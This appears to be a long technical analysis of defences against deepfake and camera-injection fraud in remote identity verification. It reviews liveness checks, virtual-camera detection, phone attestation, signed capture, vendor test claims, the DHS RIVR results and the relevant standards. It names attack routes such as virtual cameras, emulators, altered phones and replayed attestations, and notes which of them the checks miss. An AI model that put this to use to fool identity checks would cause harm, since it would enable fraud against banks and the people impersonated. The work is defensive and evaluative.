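A passive check uses a selfie or a few seconds of video. A check with six prompts of 3.1 seconds each, after two seconds of holding still, takes about 21 seconds, and the applicant also has to hold each pose. The extra time helps most when the service chooses prompts that improve detection. Firc and colleagues got nearly the same AUC from the first five actions (98.7%) as from all of them, so a longer series may only tire people.

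The complete system missed two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. At 11.1%, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants a day would reject about 1,100 of them.

Even that rate excludes sessions in which someone ran out of time, as an applicant who couldn't perform a prompt would. The researchers discarded these sessions and did not record how many there were. The volunteers were between 24 and 51 years old, and the study reports no tests with disabled people.

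Different checks exclude different people. Someone with a stiff neck or paralysis may be unable to turn the head, and someone with facial palsy may be unable to smile on request. Covering an eye requires a working arm and hand. A blind applicant can't read instructions on the screen or follow a moving target, and a deaf applicant may miss spoken instructions. Reading digits aloud excludes people who can't speak. People with a tremor may fail even a request to hold still. Rules that treat slow responses as suspicious affect many of the same people, as well as those who read the language poorly.

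Checks that require no movement also have problems. Flashing colours can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so a service should keep the changes slow and offer a way to avoid them. Bright daylight masks the screen's light, and darker skin reflects less of it, which can weaken both colour and pulse signals. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.5% accuracy in detecting live fakes from where the eyes were looking, but the researchers had to add lamps and set the screen's brightness. Gaze checks may also wrongly flag people with strabismus, whose eyes point in different directions.

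A passive check can also treat groups unequally. Li and colleagues sent genuine videos to one supplier's passive check, which accepted 78% of the women's videos as live and 46% of the men's. It accepted 67% of the videos of white people and 43% of the videos of people of colour. Each group had 100 videos, matched for recording conditions. These results are old and come from one supplier, but an overall rejection rate would not have shown these differences, so a bank should measure the rate for each group separately.

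The simplest remedy for applicants who can't perform a prompt is to let them ask for a different one. Attackers can ask too, and will choose the prompt their software handles best, so the check is only as strong as the prompt that is easiest to fake. A service could limit the choice to prompts that work about equally well against current face swaps. Applicants who can't perform any of these need a similarly secure alternative, such as a branch appointment or an identity check that doesn't depend on the face.

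## Checking that the video came from a real camera

Liveness checks and deepfake detectors examine only what a video shows, so both can accept an injected recording of the real victim. To catch it, the service has to test where the images came from. It can measure how the camera responds to commands or how the phone moved during the selfie, or it can require a signature from protected hardware in the phone.

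More realistic face swaps don't make it easier to pass tests of whether a video came from a real camera. But a face swap played on a screen and filmed with a real camera can pass, because the recording is genuine. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* therefore treats liveness checks as protecting the camera, deepfake detection as protecting the image, and injection detection as protecting the path the data takes.

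### Places where someone can replace the images

The selfie and the photograph of the identity document take the same path to the server, so both need the same protection. The table shows an image's path from the sensor to the server.

| Place | How a false image gets in | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the camera sensor and the phone's processor | Other hardware supplies the picture | A sensor that proves its identity to the processor |
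| Operating system | Software poses as a camera, or the whole phone is an emulator | Virtual camera detection; motion sensors; device attestation |
| The bank's app or web page | A modified copy submits stored images | App attestation |
| Between the app and the server | Somebody sends images without using the app | A signature tied to this session |

A signature protects an image only from the moment of signing. If the bank's app signs a selfie, the server can detect any change made on the way, but the signature is still valid if a virtual camera gave the app a fake. Signing closer to the sensor leaves an attacker fewer places to replace the image before it is signed.

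NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a service to check that the sensor is genuine, for example by detecting virtual cameras, emulators or jailbroken phones (those with the maker's restrictions removed). The guidelines recommend, but do not require, authenticating the sensor or using device attestation.

### Asking the camera to change its settings

A web page can ask the browser to change the camera's picture size or frame rate. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, which usually causes a noticeable delay. A virtual camera makes the change in software, often almost instantly, and sometimes reports a change it has not made.

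*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, that uses these differences and not the picture itself. A web application requests eight picture heights and six frame rates, including some that no ordinary camera offers. For each request, it records the value requested, the value the browser reports, the value applied and the response time.

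The researchers published two example sessions, both in Chrome on Linux. The virtual camera was a common streaming program. They give no unit for the times, which are presumably in milliseconds.

| Height requested | Real camera: size | Real camera: time | Virtual camera: size | Virtual camera: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 × 11 | 210 | 20 × 11 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 39 × 22 | 1.9 | 39 × 22 | 1.3 |
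| 240 | 320 × 240 | 94.5 | 427 × 240 | 1.6 |
| 640 | 1138 × 640 | 91.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.6 |
| 1001 | 1780 × 1001 | 92.2 | 640 × 360 | 1.2 |
| 3001 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.3 |

The real camera took an average of 82 milliseconds to respond, compared with 1.3 for the virtual one. But the real camera responded within 2 milliseconds twice, so a single quick response doesn't show that a camera is virtual. The virtual camera's limit of 360 lines isn't a reliable sign either, because the researchers attribute it to a setting in the streaming program, which another user might raise.

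No single reply is decisive, so Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a model on all of them, using gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts sessions with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a reply took longer than 50 milliseconds. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, trains each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Two versions of this method and a combination of them performed about equally well, and the researchers concluded that data quality mattered more than model complexity.

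The data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attack sessions, some with prepared images or videos and others with live face swaps. The researchers left out the camera's name, although it can identify some virtual cameras. In 2,078 of the attack sessions, about 74%, the name did not identify the software, so a bank that checked only for suspicious camera names would miss most of these attacks. Attackers had often replaced the name with something ordinary such as "front" or "back".

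### How many genuine users the camera test rejects

The AUC was above 90%, but the error rates at fixed thresholds were much less encouraging. The last column shows these rates applied to a bank with 10,000 honest applicants a day.

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Honest applicants rejected per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 1,460 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 9,170 |

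In Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' table, even the most lenient of the three settings rejects about one genuine user in seven. This contradicts their claim that the model kept a low false positive rate and could screen sessions "without significantly impacting user experience". A looser threshold would reject fewer genuine users but miss more than a tenth of the attacks.

They also suggest accepting some missed attacks at this stage and relying on liveness checks and other layers to catch them. That is more reasonable, especially if a flagged applicant only has to complete another step, but it would still send 1,460 honest people a day to that step. If the bank also received five injected deepfakes a day, the rate implied by Group-IB's figure, only about one in 325 flagged sessions would be an attack.

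The steep rise from 14.6% to 68.3% suggests that a minority of virtual cameras respond very much like real ones. The 91.7% figure for the strictest setting is shaky because the researchers tested on a fifth of the data, about 562 attacks. Since 0.1% of 562 is about half an attack, the figure depends on the one or two attack sessions that most resembled a real camera.

The mix of devices also makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. Linux accounted for 225 attack sessions but only nine genuine ones, while 77% of all genuine sessions came from Android. Camera replies depend on the operating system and browser, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Linux computers. The researchers combine the results for all platforms, but a bank would need them separately. They say that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but give no figures.

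The detector identifies only virtual cameras in browser sessions, so it misses attacks that overwrite the video after it leaves the camera or trick the victim into taking part. A correct detection doesn't prove fraud, because some honest people use virtual cameras, for example to change their background on video calls.

### How the phone moves during a selfie

People taking a selfie usually raise the phone, hold it still and lower it again, and the phone's motion sensors record this movement. An attacker who replaces only the video doesn't reproduce these sensor readings, so an emulator or a phone on a stand may supply a convincing face without the expected movement.

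Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues tested this at the Finnish company Candour and the University of Oulu in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). They added motion recording to a commercial identity verification app and collected 375 genuine recordings from 30 people, a dataset they call CanSelfie. Everyone was seated and used the same phone in a single session. The app read the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer 50 times a second. Just before the picture, people tended to tilt the phone towards vertical. They then held it steady for about a second and tilted it back.

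The first of the study's three tasks was to tell genuine recordings from attacks. The software trained only on genuine recordings and set its threshold to reject about 1% of them. The table shows how often two of the best methods missed three imitation attacks when using only the accelerometer. ROCKAD applies many random filters to a recording and measures its distance from genuine ones. The other method summarises short stretches of the recording, then makes a similar comparison.

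| Imitation attack | Recordings | Missed by ROCKAD | Missed by QUANT with three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, filming a face on another screen | 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phone in the hand, filming another screen | 11 | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Genuine movement, with the time of the selfie shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 67.8% | 77.8% |

ROCKAD rejected none of the new genuine recordings, and QUANT rejected 2.37%. The study's overall miss rates, 43.8% for ROCKAD and 32.0% for QUANT, give the three types of attack equal weight, so a bank that faces a different mix would get a different average. The perfect result for the phone on a table is based on only six attacks, and a method that catches all six could still miss nearly 40% in wider use.

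Two of the three imitations are presentation attacks. Only the shifted recordings were meant to resemble a delay from injection or live face-swapping, and both methods missed more than two-thirds of them. Rantahalvari and colleagues ran no real injections, and they state that their test is not a full evaluation of injection attacks, for which a European technical specification exists. They also exclude cases where a fraudster holds a compromised phone normally while software replaces only the camera's picture, because the phone's movement would then be genuine.

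### Recognising a person by how they hold the phone

The other two tasks tested whether the movement shows who is holding the phone. In one, the software received ten recordings of a person and had to tell that person's later attempts from other people's. The most lenient method accepted every genuine attempt and 79.94% of impostors. A stricter one still accepted 58.64% of impostors and rejected 13.04% of genuine attempts.

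In the final task, the software trained on labelled recordings of all 30 people, including those later used as impostors. The best method had an equal error rate of 1.07%. At a threshold set in advance to reject about 1% of genuine attempts, it accepted 7.01% of impostors. QUANT had an equal error rate of 5.06% but accepted 57.9% of impostors at its preset threshold. Another method accepted all of them.

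These results are of little use for checking a new applicant, because the bank has no earlier recordings of that person. They might matter in account recovery, but the customer would probably have a different phone by then and might be standing up. The researchers also found that the raw magnetometer readings contained a bias linked to the direction each participant faced. They excluded the results from those readings because a model could have used the direction to identify people. Other details specific to a single session may have helped the software in the same way without anyone noticing.

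Rantahalvari and colleagues recommend using a low motion score only as supporting evidence for rejecting someone or asking for another check. This matters most for people who can't hold a phone steadily and so rest it on a table or stand, because their recordings would resemble the one attack the software caught every time. The study included nobody who took selfies that way.

### Attestation of the phone and the app

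Attestation is a signed statement, usually from the company behind the phone's operating system, that a phone is genuine and an app on it is unmodified. Apple's version is called App Attest. *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), an Apple conference talk for developers, describes how it works.

1. The app asks the phone to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's hardware.
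2. The bank's server sends the app a challenge, a random value for one use.
3. The phone sends hardware data to Apple, which checks it and returns an attestation of the key.
4. The bank's server checks the attestation, the challenge and the identity of the app, then stores the public key.
5. When the app later submits a selfie, it adds an assertion, which is a signature from the private key that covers the data and a new challenge.

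If someone alters the signed selfie in transit, the signature no longer matches. If someone resends an old submission, the challenge is out of date and a counter inside the assertion has not increased. The server has to make these checks itself, since a modified app could report any result.

The proof depends on the state of the phone. *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, quotes Apple's documentation that a compromised app can't create valid assertions on "a genuine, unmodified Apple device". This guarantee doesn't cover a phone whose owner has altered its system.

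Apple also warns that a compromised device can obtain attestations for modified apps on other devices. In Lou's forum thread *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, an Apple engineer explains that someone could set up a phone solely for this purpose. But a phone can't sign with a key created on another phone, so signing the selfie itself protects a bank better than attesting once when the customer installs the app.

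Apple supplies a fraud metric to help find such phones. It is an approximate count of the keys attested for the app on one device over the past 30 days. Reinstalling the app also raises the count, so Apple advises against blocking people based on it alone. If every attempt created a new key, the count could still expose groups like the one in Group-IB's Indonesian case, where each device made about 24 attempts.

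Google's Play Integrity service gives an Android app's server a verdict on the device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels of verdict.

| Verdict | What it requires on Android 13 or later | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with a key supplied by Google | The owner may have altered the system, and the device may be relaying for a virtual one |
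| Device | A locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and a certified system | The phone may lack recent security updates |
| Strong | The device verdict, plus security updates from the past year | Flaws that the updates have not fixed |

According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), separate verdicts cover whether the user got the app from Google Play and whether the app is unmodified. A bank that wants protection against injection needs at least the device verdict, because a phone can pass the basic verdict with an altered operating system, where software can replace the camera's picture.

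### Testing attestation independently

Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues tested Google's service in 2025 for their paper *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android*. They sent a few requests each from several ordinary phones, emulators and a phone with an altered system. The service gave the emulators and the altered phone no device verdict, and it classified modified copies of the app on ordinary phones as unrecognised.

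They also conclude that the service doesn't detect manipulation of a running app. Their results table supports this less strongly than their text does. Every run in that part of the experiment used a modified copy of the app, and the service returned either "unrecognised" or no app verdict, so a server that required a recognised app would have rejected them all. The conclusion is still plausible, because the service assesses the app and device when the app makes a request and doesn't monitor what the app does afterwards.

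When Vargas and colleagues reused a one-time value, Google's service did not reject it, and only their own server refused the request. They also showed that someone who controls the phone can switch off checks inside the app. The bank's server therefore has to refuse any selfie that arrives without a fresh verdict tied to it.

Okunytė reported in August 2026 that Cybernews researchers had found an Android toolkit that can make fake photos and videos appear as a live camera feed during identity verification (*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*).

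### Phones that fail attestation

In its guidelines for digital identity wallets, the German interior ministry (BMI) calls for the strong verdict on Android 13 or later and the device verdict on Android 9 to 12. The Brazilian test included three ordinary phones with unaltered systems, running Android 11, 13 and 15. Only the Android 11 phone received the strong verdict, so the other two would have failed under the German rule. Three phones are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows why a bank should check how many of its own customers' phones receive a verdict before requiring it.

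Google estimated that strong verdicts fell by about 14.5% on average when it added the recent-update condition in 2025. This affects people who keep a phone after its maker stops updating it. They may have done nothing wrong, but malware can compromise their phones more easily, so the bank has a reason for caution.

People whose phones lack Google Play can't get any of the verdicts. BMI points out that key attestation, which uses the phone's hardware to prove how the system started, could cover some of these people. Others alter their phone's software for privacy or to keep an old model working, and they get the same device verdict as fraudsters.

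Google suggests extra verification for unknown devices, and Apple suggests limited access with closer monitoring, but neither recommends a simple ban. Vargas and colleagues likewise advise offering another route, so that legitimate users aren't locked out because of the variety of Android phones.

### Signing the picture when the camera takes it

Attestation covers the phone and the app but doesn't prove that a particular picture came from the phone's camera. Signed capture attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture. The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the image changes, and signs it together with a record of how the image was made.

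*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that a signature from ordinary software doesn't prove a video came from a real camera, because the software can't check whether the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor.

Jang proposes protecting the video's whole path inside the phone. The sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. Every frame then carries a code that changes if anyone alters the data, and a sequence number that prevents anyone from inserting an old frame. The processing and signing take place in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the main operating system can't read.

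A bank can't add such a sensor through an app update, so this protection depends on phone makers. Jang also says the signature links the file to a physical event, which is true only in a narrow sense. If the camera films a deepfake on a monitor, the phone would still sign the picture correctly, because the physical event is a monitor showing a deepfake.

Experience with C2PA shows that the reliability of a camera's signature also depends on the server that checks it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the specification and its tools, describes how a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.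 The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

The researchers also changed the time on a signed image, and the checking tools gave no warning. They changed the location on an image from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which had stored the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. Some signed files stopped validating within months because certificates had expired.

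A bank can avoid several of these problems because it controls both the app and the server. It can refuse revoked certificates and doesn't need to validate a selfie years later. It can also include its own challenge in the signed data, which shows that the app signed the picture during the current session. Without a challenge, a genuine photograph of the victim signed last year would still pass the signature check.

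Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence until its developers fix these weaknesses. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), certificates under version 2.3 carry a security level. This recent change could help services that accept C2PA files, because a server can distinguish a picture signed in well-protected hardware from one signed by weakly protected software.

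### Browser or app

A check in a web browser gives the bank much less evidence. App Attest requires an app registered with Apple, and Play Integrity covers Android apps, so neither can confirm that a web page is running unmodified. The page can run the camera-setting test, but only on a computer that the applicant controls. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could overwrite the replies, but argue that the effort would probably exceed the benefit. That may hold for a single small loan, but it is less convincing if one person can do the work once and sell it to many fraudsters.

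In the World Economic Forum's study, injection tools also had more success against browser checks than against apps. Desktop apps are gaining some of the protections already available on phones. App Attest now works on Macs with macOS 27. Its keys there require the default security settings, so the server can detect if somebody has switched them off.

Requiring an app excludes people without a suitable smartphone, and some others will give up rather than install it. A bank can lose fewer applicants by letting them fill in the application on a computer and use the phone only for the document and selfie. If it also accepts selfies from a browser, it needs to check those applicants further.

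NIST recommends trusted referees for people who can't complete the usual process, who may include people with disabilities, older people and those with limited access to computing devices. These referees are staff trained to judge documents and faces and to handle unusual cases. They can work in person or by video, but attackers can inject images into video calls too. NIST therefore requires staff on such calls to know the signs of manipulated media, such as long delays, poor synchronisation and uneven skin tone. The process must also include random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face.

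## Reading independent tests and standards

Most services buy their face checks from a supplier, so they have to judge them by the test results the supplier presents. According to one entry in a table published by FaceTec (2025), which sells face verification software, the laboratory BixeLab tried 48 injection attacks in October 2025, and the software rejected them all. The attacks used emulators, virtual cameras and tampering with the connection to the server, across Android, iOS and web browsers.

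The entry lists the tester, the types and number of attacks, the devices and the date, but not the share of genuine users that the software rejected at the same setting. Without that figure the perfect score means little, because software that rejects everyone also rejects all 48 attacks. Another entry, for a November 2025 test by the laboratory Ingenium, records only that the software met the limit for rejecting genuine users.

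A headline claim in iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* has the opposite gap. The company reports that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine users, but it doesn't give the number of attacks. A bank can't rank the two products from these claims.

### How many failed attacks support a claim

Suppose a check misses a share p of all attacks. The chance that it stops n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

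p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If software stops all 300 attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of attacks it lets through is just under 1%. For FaceTec's perfect score on 48 attacks, the limit is 6.1%, so the result is compatible with software that lets through one injection in 17. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same limit.

The table shows how many attacks a laboratory has to try before it can support a given limit.

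| Highest miss rate claimed | Attacks needed if none succeeds | Attacks needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent and of one kind. If BixeLab spread its 48 attacks evenly over three routes and three platforms, each combination got about five, and software that stopped all five could still have a miss rate of 45%. A bank whose customers all use browsers should ask for the results of the browser attacks alone. Repeating one fake 300 times adds little evidence, because the software will usually produce the same result each time.

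The same arithmetic applies to genuine users. If a check accepts all 100 volunteers in a test, it could still wrongly reject 3% of genuine users, or 300 people a day at a bank with 10,000 honest applicants a day.

A result stated in days or hours comes from a penetration test, in which skilled testers look for any way to get past the system. FaceTec lists one that lasted 200 hours. Such a test can find a weakness that a test using a fixed list of attacks would not, but it doesn't measure the share of attacks the system misses, so a careful buyer would want both kinds of test.

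### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

Suppliers choose which of their laboratory results to publish. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests many suppliers under the same conditions in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). DHS researchers tested matching, document checks and liveness checks separately at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. For each measure, they set a "threshold", the minimum for an effective system, and a stricter "goal". The published results do not name the suppliers, though several have identified themselves.

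In the DHS RIVR test of selfie matching, 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The software compared their selfies with the portraits on identity documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals.

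Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine users. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the facility, said that systems with high failure rates on all three phones may have had configuration or image-processing problems. Some systems had already failed to crop the face from the document photo.

For the median system, impostors from a demographic group similar to the holder's produced 11 times as many false matches as random strangers did, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against them. A thief with a choice of stolen documents will pick one whose holder looks like him, so the false match rate for random strangers understates the risk. Shufti, one of the five suppliers that met the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people and described this as strong resistance to impostors. That rate, 0.02%, is twice the goal of 0.01%, which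 only Paravision reported meeting.

Paravision also had the lowest overall false match rate, with 26 errors in nearly 8 million comparisons. Comparing each volunteer's selfie from each of three phones with every other volunteer's document gives 1,632 × 1,631 × 3, or 7.99 million comparisons. If DHS counted them this way, the comparisons reuse the same 1,632 people, and a few pairs of lookalikes could account for most of the errors.

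Good results in this part of the rally don't show that a system resists deepfakes, since a face matcher is likely to accept a good face swap.

### Most document checks failed

Researchers tested seven document validation systems on driving licences and identity cards from Maryland and California, and on fraudulent documents from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives error rates for four of the systems, identified by code name.

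| System | Forged documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DVS 3 | just under 5.7% | above the threshold |
| DVS 4 | more than 10% | more than 97% |
| DVS 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| DVS 6 | met the goal | met the threshold |

Only DVS 6 was acceptable on both measures. DVS 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of forged ones, so a forged document was more likely to pass than a genuine one.

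If a bank can't access the issuer's photographs, the document check is its main automated defence against altered card portraits like those the Hong Kong rings used. The test covered documents from two US states, so a bank in another country can't assume that DVS 6 would do as well on its own country's documents.

### Liveness results

The rally tested 18 liveness checks, 12 passive and six active. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for rejected genuine users, but only one of those eight also met the threshold for missed attacks. Of the six active systems, three met at least the threshold for missed attacks and two met the threshold for rejected genuine users.

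| System | Type | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-A 2 (code name) | active | 0% | about 6% |

Paravision's chief product officer said the results showed that passive checks are no longer the weaker option. Paravision's own result was excellent, but only one of the 12 passive systems succeeded, compared with three of the six active ones, so the results don't support the general claim.

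The active and passive systems also went through different tests. According to the press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the passive systems processed images collected earlier, while real users went through the whole capture process with the active ones. Only the active systems' results can therefore include people who failed because they misunderstood an instruction or held the phone badly. The published times aren't comparable either, because Idemia's 23 seconds is for a whole transaction and Paravision's 2.3 seconds is only the time the software took to run.

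Paravision adds that, according to DHS, some active systems made more errors with older users.

Identy.io describes its product as the only one of the 18 that let no attack through. If that is right, the product must be PAD-A 2, which rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit. At a bank with 10,000 honest applicants a day, that would be about 600 people. Aware, another supplier, also announced zero successful attacks, but only for "attack classes A and B". Both claims can be accurate, but a buyer would have to check the published results for the other attack classes and the rejection rates.

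### The extension to deepfakes

The 2025 liveness results cover attacks shown to a camera, so they don't indicate how any of the 18 systems would handle an injected face swap.

On 21 September 2026, DHS announced an expansion of the rally. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the new round targets deepfakes and AI-generated forged documents. Newsroom America lists four areas with staggered application dates: document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and "deepfake data sharing". The name of the last area suggests that the deepfake work will begin with exchanging test material rather than ranking detectors.

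*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes DHS's method for the document track, which uses genuine and counterfeit cards and smartphone images. A bank can copy this design on a small scale with its own country's documents and the phones its customers use.

### Why a liveness certificate doesn't cover injection

ISO/IEC 30107-1, part of the international standard on liveness checks, identifies nine points where someone can attack a biometric system. According to a diagram on NIST's website, ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks presented to the sensor, and the injection standards cover only replacement of the sensor's output. The other seven points, which include changing a match score, overriding the final decision and altering the stored reference, need ordinary computer security and separate tests.

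| Standard | What it covers | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Attacks shown to the camera, such as prints, screens and masks | Published; current edition from 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Images that replace the camera's picture before the software extracts the face's features | European technical specification since November 2024, for provisional use |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | The same kind of attack as CEN/TS 18099 | Working draft |
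| ISO/IEC 26655 | How to test deepfake detection in biometric systems and report the results | Approved project, not yet a standard |

In a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the laboratory holds false faces up to the camera and counts how many the software accepts for each type of attack. The laboratory does not try to replace the camera's picture, which is why the certified German supplier in Li and colleagues' test could still accept most injected fakes. The standard defines how to measure errors but sets no pass mark, so the laboratory or the certification scheme decides how many are acceptable.

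"Tested against deepfakes" can also describe a test without injection. According to its revision history, the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry certification scheme, added deepfake videos to two levels of presentation attack. If a tester plays a deepfake on a screen in front of the phone, the liveness check may reject it only because it detects the screen.

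### What the injection standards test

CEN, the European standards committee, approved CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* reproduces its opening pages. The specification separates the attack method, or how the false data gets into the system, from the attack instrument, the false image or video itself. A defence can target either, for example by detecting a virtual camera or a face swap. The laboratory also tests genuine users, which makes it harder for a system to pass by rejecting everyone.

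The specification does not cover presentation attacks, so a supplier needs a separate test for prints and masks. It also does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold keys, so a bank that relies on signed selfies would need other evidence that the phone stores the signing key safely.

CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years and planned to ask its members after two whether to make it a full European standard. That review is due around the end of 2026. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the project page for ISO/IEC 25456, lists a working draft with almost the same scope as the European text. The test laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. Until then,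 according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, CEN/TS 18099 is the only formal specification in use for this purpose.

Standards for deepfake detectors are further behind. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* describes ISO/IEC 26655, a project meant to make test results comparable and repeatable. Suppliers can't yet be certified under it, so buyers have to examine each deepfake test individually, starting with the generators it used.

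### Levels of difficulty

CEN/TS 18099 rates an attack by how hard it is to prepare and carry out. It assigns points for the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge the attack requires, the access needed to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone watches the attacker. The total determines the level of the test.

David Yambay of iBeta recalled the limits as 39 points for a "Substantial" test and 49 for a "High" one. Substantial attacks include virtual cameras and emulators. A High test includes the easier attacks as well as harder ones, such as changes deep in a phone's operating system.

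The rating of an attack can fall over time. Suppose an attack scores 45 because it takes an expert several weeks, which puts it in the High test. If somebody then sells a ready-made tool, the points for time and expertise drop, and the total might fall to 35, which would move the attack to the Substantial test. A Substantial certificate from the previous year wouldn't cover that attack, although its wording would be the same as a new certificate's. The date of the test therefore matters even if the supplier hasn't changed its product.

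Laboratories also number their levels differently, as the labels in suppliers' documents show.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iBeta injection Level 3 | High under CEN/TS 18099 |
| Ingenium injection Level 2 | Equivalent to High, according to FaceTec |
| BixeLab Level 5 | Injection attacks, with no CEN level given in FaceTec's table |
| Level 3 in a liveness test | Presentation attacks only, such as realistic masks |

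A buyer can avoid the confusion by asking for the name of the standard and its own word for the level.

iBeta counts an attack as stopped whichever part of the system stops it, and Yambay considers this reasonable because the outcome is what matters. It does mean that the result belongs to the whole configuration the laboratory tested. If the supplier's app stopped most of the injections by refusing altered phones, a bank that buys only the face analysis and connects it to its own app can't expect the same result.

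A certificate also applies only to the platform and version tested. FaceTec's Ingenium test used version 9.7.92 of its Android software. The High certificate that Identomat, another supplier, earned for its iOS software does not cover its Android or browser version.

### What NIST requires

NIST replaced the third edition of its identity proofing rules with a fourth, SP 800-63A-4, in July 2025. These rules bind US federal agencies, and other organisations use them as a benchmark. Unlike ISO/IEC 30107-3, they set numerical limits.

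| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate, comparing a selfie with one claimed identity | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate | 1 in 100 |
| False alarms when searching a whole database for a face | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | below 7% |
| Error rate for any demographic group | at most 25% worse than for everyone |
| Forged documents accepted | 10% |
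| Genuine documents rejected | 10% |
| Injection attacks accepted | no limit |

The IAPAR differs from the missed-attack rate because it counts only attacks that pass both the liveness check and the face matcher. If a liveness check misses 12% of masks, but the matcher rejects half of those because they are poor likenesses, the IAPAR is 6% and the system complies. If the attacks used sharp photographs of the victim, the matcher would reject almost none of them, and the two rates would be nearly equal. A supplier that quotes a low IAPAR should therefore say how good the likenesses were.

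NIST illustrates its demographic rule with an overall non-match rate of 0.6%, which allows a rate of at most 0.75% for any group. The groups to consider are defined by sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance, and the service can't set a different threshold for each group.

Few tests are large enough to check the 25% rule. Estimating a 1% non-match rate to within a quarter of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 independent attempts from each group, and doing the same for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 takes more than 600,000 independent comparisons per group. The rally had 1,632 volunteers in total. A supplier may say its product meets the 25% rule only because the test was too small to detect a larger difference.

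NIST requires independent tests at regular intervals. The verification service must also assess its software under conditions much like its own, including the devices it expects users to have, and publish the results. A bank that uses an outside service can therefore ask where to find those results.

### The clauses on injection and forged media

In section 3.14, NIST lists the measures a service must take against injection but doesn't specify how well they must work. The service must check that the sensor is genuine, look for signs of forgery, and send all data over authenticated, protected channels. NIST also recommends looking for traces of known deepfake tools and having people review the software's decisions.

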